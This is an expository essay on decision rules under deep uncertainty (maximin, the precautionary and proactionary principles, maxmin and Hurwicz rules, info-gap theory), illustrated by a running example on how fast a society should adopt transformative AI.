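The economist Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin and its relatives were the prevailing view of rational choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. They lost that position as critics worked out what the rules recommend in particular cases. Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants to go. For the same reason, someone who always followed the rule could never cross a street or get married.

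Harsanyi objects that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on one event, no matter how unlikely it is. The society in the table would choose Hold even if the Worst scenario had a one-in-a-billion chance and the best result were 150 million instead of 150.

Defenders can reply that the rule applies only under certain conditions. Airlines have accident records, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job, so two of Rawls's conditions fail and he wouldn't have told her to use maximin. This reply answers the example, but Harsanyi also claimed that when maximin does give sensible advice, maximising expected utility would lead to results that are as good or nearly as good.

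Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a safe option yields 0, and a risky one yields either a gain of *G* or a loss of 100. The risky option has the higher expected utility if the probability of the loss is below *G*/(*G* + 100). For a gain of 1, that limit is about 1%. A person with no usable probabilities can hardly be confident that the probability of the loss is below 1%, so she should play safe, as maximin recommends. For a gain of 150, the limit is 60%, so she should take the risk if the probability of the loss is 5% but not if it is 80%. Maximin recommends the safe option in both cases, so it can easily lead her to the wrong choice.

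Other economists objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin, since anyone else would accept a slightly lower minimum for a large enough gain. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes the chooser has probabilities, which she lacks. He accepts a version of the objection for cases where the probabilities have known limits, such as a chance of a terrible outcome between 0.02% and 0.05%. The economist Milton Friedman argued that people always have probabilities, because their choices can always be read as bets. Sunstein replies that he could infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but this wouldn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty.

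### Large gains and transformative AI

Transformative AI plausibly meets two of Rawls's three conditions. There is no record of similar cases to estimate probabilities from, and hardly anyone could accept human extinction. It is less clear whether it meets the third condition, that people care little about the gains.

People might be nearly indifferent to the gains if AI mainly brought more wealth to those who already live well. But a person who expects AI to bring much longer lives can't claim to be. Longer lives drove the highest acceptable risks in Jones's and Bostrom's models. The condition also assumes a guaranteed minimum, which Hold provides only if the baseline is safe.

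Rawls's argument therefore doesn't support giving up transformative AI unless its benefits would be small. It better supports precautions that keep most of the benefits. Elster thought maximin appropriate where the options have the same best outcome, and a small difference in the best outcomes shouldn't matter much. Suppose the society could add an emergency stop to Fast that would change its worst result from −100 to −40 and its best from 150 to 145. Leaving out the stop would risk losing 60 more for the chance to gain 5 more, so the society should include it without waiting for an estimate of the chance of a collapse.

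Sunstein reports the complaint that maximin is trivial if its defenders restrict it to cases where removing a possible catastrophe costs little, because people should obviously pay $1 to do that. The complaint is fair in theory, but in politics opponents of a cheap measure can still argue that nobody has proved the danger, and the precautionary principle is a reply to that argument.

### The precautionary principle

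*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the precautionary principle. In the weak form, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is not a reason to refrain from precautions, while in the strong form it is a reason to take them.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a weak version of the precautionary principle, and *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* counts it among the earliest major formulations. It provides that when serious or irreversible harm threatens the environment, governments may not use scientific doubt as an excuse to put off "cost-effective measures" against it. The word "cost-effective" allows a society to weigh what a precaution costs. A society that applied this wording to the table could still choose Gradual, or even Fast with an emergency stop.

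The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes a strong form that goes much further, requiring people who propose an activity to prove that it is safe even if the possible damage is neither serious nor irreversible. Nobody could prove Gradual safe while the Worst scenario remains possible, so the society would be left with Hold. Maximin gives the same result, but here Rawls's conditions aren't there to justify it. Buchak lists three common criticisms of the strong form: it lacks an adequate justification, it is vague, and it concentrates on one kind of worst case although precautions have risks of their own.

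*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to act on AI. It holds that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore requires governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists don't agree on its probability. The paper acknowledges that the principle's exact legal content remains disputed. Its observation that the risk is "non-zero" gives this argument little support, because the same is true of many disasters that nobody should prepare for. A 2022 survey it cites gives better support, since over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If the obligation exists, it doesn't specify how much states must do, and gradual adoption under supervision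 might satisfy it.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin justify precaution without giving special weight to the worst case. In a passage that *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes, they compare an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will make the poorly understood option look better than it is. Precaution corrects this bias, which in the table would mean lowering Fast's numbers before applying any rule. But the correction depends on surprises being mostly bad, and people would have to show that for each technology.

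### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Maximin also ignores what people know about probabilities. Suppose everyone in the society agrees that the Worst scenario has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and that the other three scenarios are equally likely. Under maxmin expected utility, they find each option's lowest expected utility across that range and choose the option for which this value is highest.

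| Option | Expected utility if Worst has probability 0.1 | If Worst has probability 0.4 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast | 44 | −4 | −4 |

They now choose Gradual. If the set contained a single distribution, the method would be the same as maximising expected utility. If it contained every possible distribution, including one in which the Worst scenario is certain, the method would be the same as maximin. Harsanyi's New Yorker can take the job in Chicago if every probability of a crash in her set is tiny.

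Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences fit this method. They began with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a bettor thinks that the unknown urn may contain anything from 30 to 70 red balls out of 100. Bets on red and on black then each have a 30% chance of winning in the worst case, so she prefers to bet on the urn with exactly 50 of each. But she can protect herself against not knowing the probabilities by mixing these two equally good bets. If she tosses a coin to decide which colour to name, her chance of winning from the unknown urn is 50% whatever it contains.

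The independence condition of expected utility theory rules out any benefit from such a mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace it with two other conditions. Certainty-independence requires a person who prefers A to B to keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure result. The preference may change when they are mixed with another gamble. Uncertainty aversion requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a requirement to prefer options that do better in every scenario, these conditions hold exactly when a person chooses as if by maxmin expected utility over some set of distributions. Her preferences determine that set uniquely unless she is indifferent between all options.

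The set comes from a person's preferences, so it doesn't simply record her evidence. A wide set may mean that she knows little, or that she is very cautious about what she doesn't know. In the table, only the upper end of the range matters. Reducing the lower end from 0.1 to 0.001 changes nothing, while raising the upper end above 0.57 makes Hold the best option. This is a problem for decisions about AI, where the estimates of the probability of catastrophe that Growiec and Prettner collected run from 0% to almost 100%. If the society includes every published estimate, one pessimist can decide the outcome against any number of optimists. If it leaves some out, the outcome depends largely on which experts it chooses to trust.

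*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by giving worse outcomes more weight than by a dislike of unknown probabilities. A person could give worse outcomes more weight even if she knew all the probabilities. This seems right about catastrophes, since a known 20% chance of collapse is hardly more acceptable than a chance somewhere between 10% and 30%.

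### Sunstein's limited defence

In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered maximin a bad general rule for regulation that would probably reduce well-being, but an attractive one in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or terrible enough that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour removing it. In the third, the distribution of outcomes has "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual. In the fourth, regulators can't assign probabilities at all, and this is the only situation where maximin clearly does something that expected values can't.

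His 2024 essay proposes a rough cost-benefit test for that situation. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. They need some idea of the size of the gains and losses, but no probabilities. Suppose allowing a technology, rather than banning it, would bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would require the ban, which would be silly if the country can easily afford $10 million. In the running example, choosing Hold over Gradual avoids a possible loss of 20 but gives up a possible gain of 60, so the test counts against Hold. Between Gradual and Fast, the worst results differ by 80 and the best by 90, so the test doesn't settle the choice.

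Sunstein also considers a society that faces many hazards. Some could be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, while others would be less severe, though still very bad, and have probabilities as high as 90%. Under maximin, the society would spend money on removing the potential catastrophes first, and might have nothing left for the harms that are very likely. He finds indirect support for a more moderate approach in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing income. Most people preferred to maximise the average income while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, rather than maximise only the average or only the lowest income. If the society in the table treated −30 as the minimum acceptable outcome, it would exclude Fast and then, assuming equal probabilities, choose Gradual over Hold.

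Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and the precaution isn't very burdensome. His closing advice is less restrained. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he says, "so be it". That is hard to reconcile with his warning that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety, since people could die without those gains.

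## The objection that uncertainty is not only a threat

Under maximin, Gradual is rejected because it could lose 20, regardless of its possible gain of 60. Many critics find this absurd, but they disagree about what the mistake is. Some blame the definition of risk, which excludes gains before anyone has drawn up a table. Others blame the search for scenarios, because people who set out to list risks come up with disasters. Some accept the table but object to a measure that counts only its losses. Others object to the zeros in the Hold row, which are correct only if doing nothing does no harm.

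### Whether a gain can be a risk

Knight's theory of profit depends on uncertainty producing gains as well as losses. A champagne maker who knows what share of her bottles will burst can treat the breakages as a cost. Her competitors do the same, so the price of champagne covers the breakages and nobody makes a profit from them. Profit and unexpected losses both come only from things that nobody could measure beforehand, so a society that removed all such uncertainty would remove profit too. Knight suspected, though, that entrepreneurs as a group lose money.

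ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive or negative. The consultant David Hillson had already argued in *Extending the Risk Process to Manage Opportunities* (2002) that managers should handle threats and opportunities in one process, for example by trying to make threats less likely and opportunities more likely. If the society in the running example has a target of 30, Gradual's result is a positive risk in the Best scenario, where it exceeds the target by 30, and a negative risk in the Good scenario, where it falls short by 10.

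The FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for measuring cyber risk, rejects the idea of positive risk. It defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. A practitioner with almost thirty years in risk management, writing for the institute, reports that no client had ever meant anything else by "risk", and that colleagues who accepted the wider definition, which includes gains, could never give a practical example of using it.

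The reply also raises a logical objection to equating risk with uncertainty. Someone who puts the chance of a break-in at between 50% and 70% is uncertain, but the danger is the break-in, not the width of the range. The author offers this only as a gut feeling, but extreme cases support it. An option that yields −100 in every scenario has a certain result, so equating risk with uncertainty would give it no risk. An option that yields 150 in one scenario and 0 in the others has a very uncertain result, but it can't leave the society worse off than Hold.

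The Institute concedes that "positive risk" makes sense to a client who thinks in terms of variation around an objective, so little disagreement remains. If an analyst reserves the word "risk" for losses and lists gains under another heading, the table will still contain the same twelve numbers. The definition matters mainly in an organisation that has a procedure for risks but none for gains, because decision-makers may then never hear about the gains.

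### The scenarios people think of

*Transforming project risk management into project uncertainty management* (Ward and Chapman, 2003) argues that all current methods of project risk management narrow what people consider, partly because the word "risk" makes them think of threats and events. A focus on events covers a supplier's bankruptcy but can miss more general sources of uncertainty, such as a client's indecision about what a building is for, which could make the project much better or much worse. Ward and Chapman would therefore turn project risk management into "uncertainty management". *How to Manage Project Opportunity and Risk* (Chapman and Ward, 2011) adds that projects exist to bring about beneficial change, so pursuing opportunities is central to them from the start.

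An online experiment supports this objection. Leitch (2005), in *Uncertainty*, asked volunteers to pick a familiar undertaking, such as extending a house or planning a wedding, and then list its "risks", "sets of risks", "risk factors" or "areas of uncertainty", with no explanation of these terms. People given any of the three phrases containing "risk" listed bad things that might happen, except those who had picked buying a company, who listed things they would want to find out. Many of the people asked for areas of uncertainty listed things that were neither good nor bad, and this group proposed slightly more actions aimed at learning more.

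Leitch gives no sample size or percentages, so it's hard to judge how strong the effect is. The neutral wording didn't produce lists of windfalls, so it seems to remove a bias towards threats without making people good at imagining gains. In Leitch's experience of running such meetings, asking for gains directly doesn't work well, because managers asked for "opportunities" list things they could already do, and those asked for "upside risks" list risks.

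A biased list of scenarios can do more damage than a cautious rule. Suppose the society asks only what could go wrong with Fast, and so lists only the Worst and Poor scenarios. If these two are equally likely, Fast averages −55, Gradual −10 and Hold 0. Expected utility maximisers would then choose Hold, just as followers of maximin do. No decision rule can make up for missing scenarios, not even one that counts windfalls in an option's favour, as info-gap theory does with its measure of opportuneness.

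### Harm from doing nothing

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the serious mistake was to regard inaction as safe. Days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he defended his earlier thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, because people who can't act until they know how things will turn out can't do anything new. The steam engine would never have passed such a test. He thought safety comes largely from experience, since first models are unreliable and later ones improve once people have seen the early ones fail. By preventing accidents, a ban also prevents people from learning from them.

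For Wildavsky, the question about nuclear power was whether it was more dangerous than the other energy sources that would be available within ten years at a price people would pay. More expensive energy hurts poor people's health as well as their incomes. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he later used the term "opportunity benefits" for what people give up when they avoid a risk. Bostrom relies on the same idea when he compares launching superintelligence to surgery for a fatal disease.

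Part of the evidence is that people in rich countries live longer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, quote an estimate that for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, an expensive regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents. Such estimates are hard to interpret, because good health also raises people's incomes. But the article's main point doesn't depend on this estimate. Supporters of a regulation can't show that it improves health by assuming that it doesn't also harm it.

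Wildavsky wanted societies to rely less on anticipation (preventing harms in advance) and more on resilience (the ability to recover from them). Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, when, and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that are useful whatever happens, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation. Wildavsky would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate the energy industry, because a variety of energy sources protects against surprises.

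In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) turned the complaint about inaction into a logical objection. The strong precautionary principle demands regulation even if the evidence of a danger is speculative and the cost is high, but regulation creates dangers too. Slow drug approval protects people from badly tested medicines, but others die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

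His example with the best numbers is arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved from five to more than a hundred lives a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. The strong principle therefore forbids the strict limit, the loose limit and everything in between. In the last section, Hold was the only option this principle permitted the society. If holding back might also lead to deaths, the principle permits no option at all.

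Sunstein then explains why so many people find the principle useful. He thinks its users most often overlook the wider effects of regulation, concentrating on one hazard and missing the risks that controlling it would create. In many cases loss aversion also plays a large part, because people dislike a loss much more than they value a gain of the same size. They see harm from a new technology as a loss but a missed improvement only as a gain they never had, so they guard against the harm and overlook the improvement. Many people also believe that nature is basically benign, which makes the status quo look safer than it is.

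An error in the baseline can change even what maximin recommends. Suppose a disease that the technology would cure makes Hold worth −30 in every scenario, while the other two rows stay the same. Gradual then has the best worst-case result, −20, so a society that cares only about the worst case should adopt the technology in stages.

Defenders of precaution can reply that Sunstein attacks a version that many official texts don't use. He accepts the weak versions himself, and thinks them useful against private groups that demand conclusive proof of harm before anyone regulates them. He also finds the European Commission's guidance of 2000 mostly sensible, because it calls for officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. The charge of paralysis is also much weaker if the principle covers only catastrophes, since most regulations don't threaten to cause one. Sunstein's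 later defence of maximin relies on a similar restriction.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as an alternative to the precautionary principle, basing it largely on discussions at a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, which favoured using technology to overcome human limits. He accuses supporters of the precautionary principle of imagining each technology at its worst while assuming that forgoing it will have no disastrous consequences. He argues that decision-makers should consider all reasonable options, including no action, estimate the opportunities they would lose by abandoning a technology, and treat technological and natural risks alike.

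An expected utility maximiser would ask for much the same. But More also puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction, and he would consider restrictions only if the possible harm is severe and also has a significant probability. These additions undo the symmetry. Under deep uncertainty nobody can prove much, so whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. Strong precaution leads to Hold because nobody can show that the Worst scenario won't happen, while More's principle leads to Fast, or something close to it, because nobody can show that it has a significant probability.

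The same requirement could rule out precautions against a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. More also advises dealing with proven threats before hypothetical ones, which puts any unprecedented danger last. He does prioritize irreversible harms, but only when people are choosing among measures against side effects.

Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, compare the precautionary principle to presuming a technology guilty until proven innocent, and the proactionary principle to presuming it innocent until proven guilty. They argue that the two are fairly similar when officials use them to make policy. This is plausible for the moderate versions, since the European Commission's guidance and More's list both recommend keeping measures in proportion to the danger and accounting for the losses a restriction would cause.

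### Existential hope

Writers on humanity's long-term future have had a term for the worst turn of events but none for the best. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) noticed this gap in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* while looking for a better definition of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply it to a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. The takeover seems as bad as a catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition if people eventually escaped, because the loss wouldn't be permanent.

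They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover then lowers expected value from 100 to 5, and a later escape raises it back to 100. They call such an increase an existential eucatastrophe, using a word that Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn in fairy tales. They call the chance of such an event an existential hope.

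They object that people who count only averted disasters as progress will undervalue work that turns a good future into a much better one. In the running example with equally likely scenarios, moving ten percentage points of probability from Worst to Poor raises Fast's expected utility by 9, while moving ten points from Good to Best raises it by 11.

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers how useful the idea is in practice. One reason for doubt is that the better things are already going, the less room there is for a eucatastrophe. If humanity's expected value is already 60% of the best possible, no event can double it, while a catastrophe could still destroy nearly all of it. Existential hope is therefore most useful to people who think the future will probably fall far short of its potential. The definition also depends on probabilities, so people who disagree about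 them will disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks escape from the regime is almost certain may not count the takeover as a catastrophe.

### Ruin, and who bears the losses

Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a magazine review of Wildavsky's book, describes a society in which very large numbers of people make small ventures and some fail. The rest can learn from those failures, but an error that destroys everyone leaves nobody to learn from it and no later chances of gain.

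Repeating a good bet makes the problem worse. Suppose each new technology has a 95% chance of making a society 20% better off and a 5% chance of destroying it. After twenty such technologies, the society's expected welfare is nearly 14 times its starting level, but it has only a 36% chance of still existing. For the same reason, Knight makes an exception for gambles that stake a person's whole fortune.

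An expected utility maximiser can answer that ruin is so bad because of all the good it prevents, and that the utility assigned to ruin should therefore already include every lost chance of gain. This is correct, but those losses are hard to estimate when filling in the table. If the −100 for Fast covers only the damage in the first years after an irreversible collapse, it understates the loss, and comparing it with a gain of 150 is misleading.

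A single number for the whole society also doesn't show who gains and who loses. An advocate of the proactionary principle, interviewed in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, compares it to the saying "No pain, no gain", but the people who suffer the pain may not be the ones who gain. Holbrook and Briggle's example is hydraulic fracturing, which an oil company first tried on a gas well in 1947. The engineers had reason to expect higher output, and in 1949 the treated wells produced 75% more on average. But this knowledge didn't cover what the chemicals might do to groundwater, and the companies that earn the profits don't bear the full burden of contamination. If Fast's 150 in the Best scenario consisted of 200 for the technology's owners and −50 for everyone else, most citizens would have good reason to vote against Fast.

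More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. These may be enough for a polluted well, if its owner can prove the cause and the company responsible still has money, but they do nothing for people who die. Unequal losses are also a problem for precaution, because the victims of a bad drug can complain and sue, while patients who die waiting for a good one may never know that it would have saved them.

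Developers often know more about their technology than anyone else, but they also profit when other people believe in its benefits, which is a reason to distrust their estimates. Some advocates of caution also have a stake in the outcome. Sunstein notes that European farmers invoke precaution to hold back American competitors, who are far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. A sensible response is to ask for evidence of the same quality for promised benefits as for predicted harms. Leaving benefits out because the people who describe them are biased would bias the decision toward caution.

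### How AI policy documents count benefits

Recent AI policy documents mention benefits more often than they measure them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues acknowledges significant benefits, but its main parts cover what AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how to manage those risks. It would be much more useful for filling in the Worst and Poor columns of a decision table than the Good and Best ones.

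*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* comes closer to a balanced account in its discussion of a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. It counts the benefits that states would forgo by wrongly halting as a harm, as Wildavsky wanted. Weighing that mistake against wrongly continuing still requires an estimate of how large those benefits are.

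Official texts define risk differently. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of NIST, the American standards agency, adapts its definition from ISO 31000 and counts both positive and negative impacts of AI systems. It also calls for organisations to document the expected benefits. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as the FAIR Institute does. However, the European Commission must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks since August 2025, but the Act has no similar clause on benefits for these duties.

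A regulator who sets a maximum acceptable risk implicitly makes an assumption about benefits. Under the break-even formula from the models of transformative AI, 1% is the highest acceptable chance of extinction only if success would improve the future by about 1%. A regulator who sets the limit that low should say whether she expects very little from the technology or has another reason for caution, such as distrust of the risk estimates or a belief that losses should count for more than gains.

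## Rules that score good surprises as well as bad ones

A society without probabilities can still give gains some weight by looking at each option's best result as well as its worst. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the simplest way to do this in 1951. His rule puts a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, on the best result and the rest on the worst:

score = *a* × best result + (1 − *a*) × worst result.

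When *a* is 0, the rule is the same as maximin, and when *a* is 1, only the best result counts. In the running example, Hold scores 0, Gradual scores 80*a* − 20 and Fast scores 250*a* − 100. Hold scores highest if *a* is below 0.25, Gradual from there up to about 0.47, and Fast above that.

A standard objection is that the rule leaves out every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose one plan yields −20 in the Worst, Poor and Good scenarios and 61 in the Best, while another yields −20 in the Worst and 60 in the other three. The second plan is better by 80 in the Poor and Good scenarios and worse by only 1 in the Best, but the first scores higher at every value of *a* above 0.

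The extreme outcomes can also be implausible. Suppose the society adds a far-fetched fifth scenario in which Fast yields 1,000 and the other options do no better than before. Fast then wins whenever *a* is above 0.09. Hurwicz's rule therefore needs a condition to exclude invented windfalls, similar to the one defenders of maximin needed to exclude invented disasters.

The other standard objection is that nothing determines the right value of *a*. A person can measure her own *a* by asking what is the smallest sure amount she would accept instead of an option that yields either 0 or 100 with unknown probabilities. If her answer is 30, her *a* is 0.3. But this only describes her attitude. An official with an *a* of 0.2 would choose Hold and one with an *a* of 0.5 would choose Fast, and no evidence about the technology could show which of them is right. Disagreement about *a* matters less when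 both values fall in the same range, since anyone with an *a* between 0.25 and 0.47 would choose Gradual.

### Mixing the best and worst expectations

Hurwicz's rule does not use what people know about probabilities. Alpha-maxmin expected utility applies the same idea to a set of probability distributions, putting a weight *a* on an option's highest expected utility in the set and 1 − *a* on its lowest. (Many economists put alpha on the lowest instead.) With the earlier ranges of 8 to 22 for Gradual and −4 to 44 for Fast, Gradual scores 8 + 14*a* and Fast scores −4 + 48*a*, so Fast scores higher when *a* is above about 0.35. Hold never scores highest, because even Gradual's lowest expected utility is above 0.

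In this table, choosing a weight amounts to choosing a probability for the Worst scenario. Gradual and Fast both do worst when that probability is 0.4 and best when it is 0.1. A weight of 0.35 is therefore equivalent to a probability of about 0.29, at which the two options broke even under expected utility.

The weight has a new effect only when the options' worst cases are at different ends of the range, as in Ellsberg's bets. With 30 to 70 red balls in the unknown urn, as before, a bet on either colour has a value of 0.3 + 0.4*a*, compared with 0.5 for a bet on the known urn. A bettor therefore prefers the known urn for both colours if *a* is below 0.5, and the unknown urn for both if *a* is above 0.5. A small minority of Ellsberg's respondents did the latter, which maxmin expected utility can't explain.

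This flexibility makes it harder to tell beliefs from attitudes. A bettor who uses the range from 30 to 70 and a weight of 0.25 values either bet at 0.4, as does a more pessimistic bettor who thinks the range is 40 to 60 and considers only the worst case. A society that wants to keep its evidence separate from its optimism would have to agree on the range of probabilities before discussing *a*.

### Info-gap theory

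Hurwicz's rule requires people to say how good and how bad each result could be. In info-gap theory, they start from an estimate and ask how wrong it would have to be to make a difference. The name refers to the gap between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly.

Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory. *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with a beam that carries an evenly spread load. Engineers have an estimate of the load but don't know how far off the estimate may be. If the beam has length *L* and breaks when the bending moment exceeds *M*, it can carry a load of up to 8*M*/*L*² per metre. Its robustness is that limit minus the estimated load. Engineers can calculate this margin without knowing how likely any load is.

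The general theory has an uncertainty model, which is a family of sets of possible values. There is one set for each value of *h*, the horizon of uncertainty, and the family meets two conditions:

1. Contraction: when *h* is 0, the set contains only the estimate.
2. Nesting: as *h* grows, each set contains all the smaller ones.

Nobody knows how large *h* really is, and it usually has no upper limit. The people deciding also choose two levels of outcome, a requirement that they must meet and a windfall that they would like to make possible. Each option then gets two scores:

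robustness = the largest *h* at which every value in the set meets the requirement;

opportuneness = the smallest *h* at which at least one value in the set produces the windfall.

High robustness is good because only a large error can cause failure, while low opportuneness is good because a small error in the right direction is enough for a windfall. The scores are deliberately asymmetric, since robustness guarantees that the requirement is met for errors up to a certain size, whereas opportuneness only makes the windfall possible.

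To apply this to the running example, suppose the society's estimates are the averages under equal probabilities, 15 for Gradual and 20 for Fast. Its analysts think Fast's outcome is four times as hard to predict, so they give Gradual a scale of 10 and Fast a scale of 40. At horizon *h*, the outcome can lie anywhere within *h* × scale of the estimate, so

robustness = (estimate − requirement)/scale;

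opportuneness = (windfall − estimate)/scale.

An *h* of 1 means that Gradual's outcome lies between 5 and 25 and Fast's between −20 and 60. The society is sure of at least 0 if *h* is no more than 15/10 = 1.5 with Gradual, or 20/40 = 0.5 with Fast. An outcome of 60 is possible only if *h* is at least 45/10 = 4.5 with Gradual, or 40/40 = 1 with Fast. Gradual is therefore three times as robust, but Fast needs less than a quarter of the favourable surprise to reach 60.

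Hold always yields 0, so it meets a requirement of 0 whatever happens, but it fails any higher requirement and can never produce a windfall. A society that required only 0 and looked only at robustness would choose Hold, as it would under maximin. The approach therefore favours adoption only if the society wants some improvement.

The robustness of the other two options also depends on what the society requires:

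| Required outcome | Robustness of Gradual | Robustness of Fast |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 13.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.125 |

The two curves cross at a requirement of about 13.3. Gradual is more robust below that point, and Fast is more robust above it. Ben-Haim calls a choice like this, where the option with the better estimate is more uncertain, an innovation dilemma. A society with modest needs should prefer the familiar option for its robustness, while one with ambitious needs should prefer the new option, because the familiar one would probably fall short even if everything went as expected.

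Ben-Haim also uses these curves to argue against choosing the option with the best estimate. He points out that an option has zero robustness when the requirement equals its estimate, since the slightest error in the wrong direction would cause failure. But this applies to Gradual at 15 as much as to Fast at 20, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer Gradual. The stronger reason is that Gradual tolerates more error than Fast at any requirement below 13.3.

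That conclusion depends on the scales. If the analysts had given Fast a scale of 12 instead of 40, its robustness at a requirement of 0 would be 1.67, and it would beat Gradual. Info-gap theory doesn't require probabilities, but in this example analysts must still judge how much less predictable one option is than another, and that judgment may be almost as hard to defend as a probability.

### Giving up robustness for a chance of windfalls

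Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that for a broad class of problems, asking for a higher reward always makes an option less robust. He calls this a gambler's theorem because people have to decide how much security to give up for a higher reward without knowing the odds. A companion theorem shows that a larger windfall always requires a larger *h*.

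He illustrates the conflict between security and windfalls with a manufacturer who has to decide how much to make without knowing her production costs. With his figures, if she lowers the profit she insists on from 0.2 to 0.1, the most robust plan is to cut output by three quarters. She can then absorb an unexpected rise in unit costs of 6 times her basic profit margin, up from 3.5 times. But this almost rules out a windfall profit of 2, which would require unit costs to fall by 89 times that margin, up from 19 times.

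Robustness and opportuneness don't always conflict, however. Whether they do depends on what a change affects:

- If a change halves Fast's scale to 20 and leaves its estimate alone, its robustness at a requirement of 0 doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the *h* needed for an outcome of 60 also doubles, from 1 to 2.
- If safety research raises Gradual's estimate from 15 to 25, its robustness rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and the *h* needed for an outcome of 60 falls from 4.5 to 3.5, so both scores improve.
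- If an emergency stop halves only the possible shortfalls of Fast, its robustness doubles and its chance of a windfall is unaffected. The sets need not be symmetrical around the estimate.

When the scores do conflict, the theory has no equivalent of Hurwicz's *a* to combine them. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, expects that most people will rank options by robustness and use opportuneness to fine-tune the choice. This gives gains much less weight than the definitions imply. With a requirement of 5, for example, the society would choose Gradual, because its robustness is 1 and Fast's is 0.375. Fast can achieve a windfall much more easily, but that might never affect the decision. If the society wanted windfalls to matter, it would have to set a minimum robustness and then choose the most opportune option that meets it.

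### Surprises that reveal a mistake

In info-gap terms, uncertainty is pernicious when it threatens failure and propitious when it could bring a windfall. In *Evidence and uncertainty* (2024), Ben-Haim argues that this distinction also affects what evidence people should look for. True evidence can make people less certain by showing that they were wrong. When a patient with acute leukaemia has a fever, the usual cause is infection. A test that finds no infection leaves the doctor less sure of the cause but keeps her from treating the wrong one. People therefore have reason to reduce uncertainty to avoid failure, but also to increase it to discover their mistakes.

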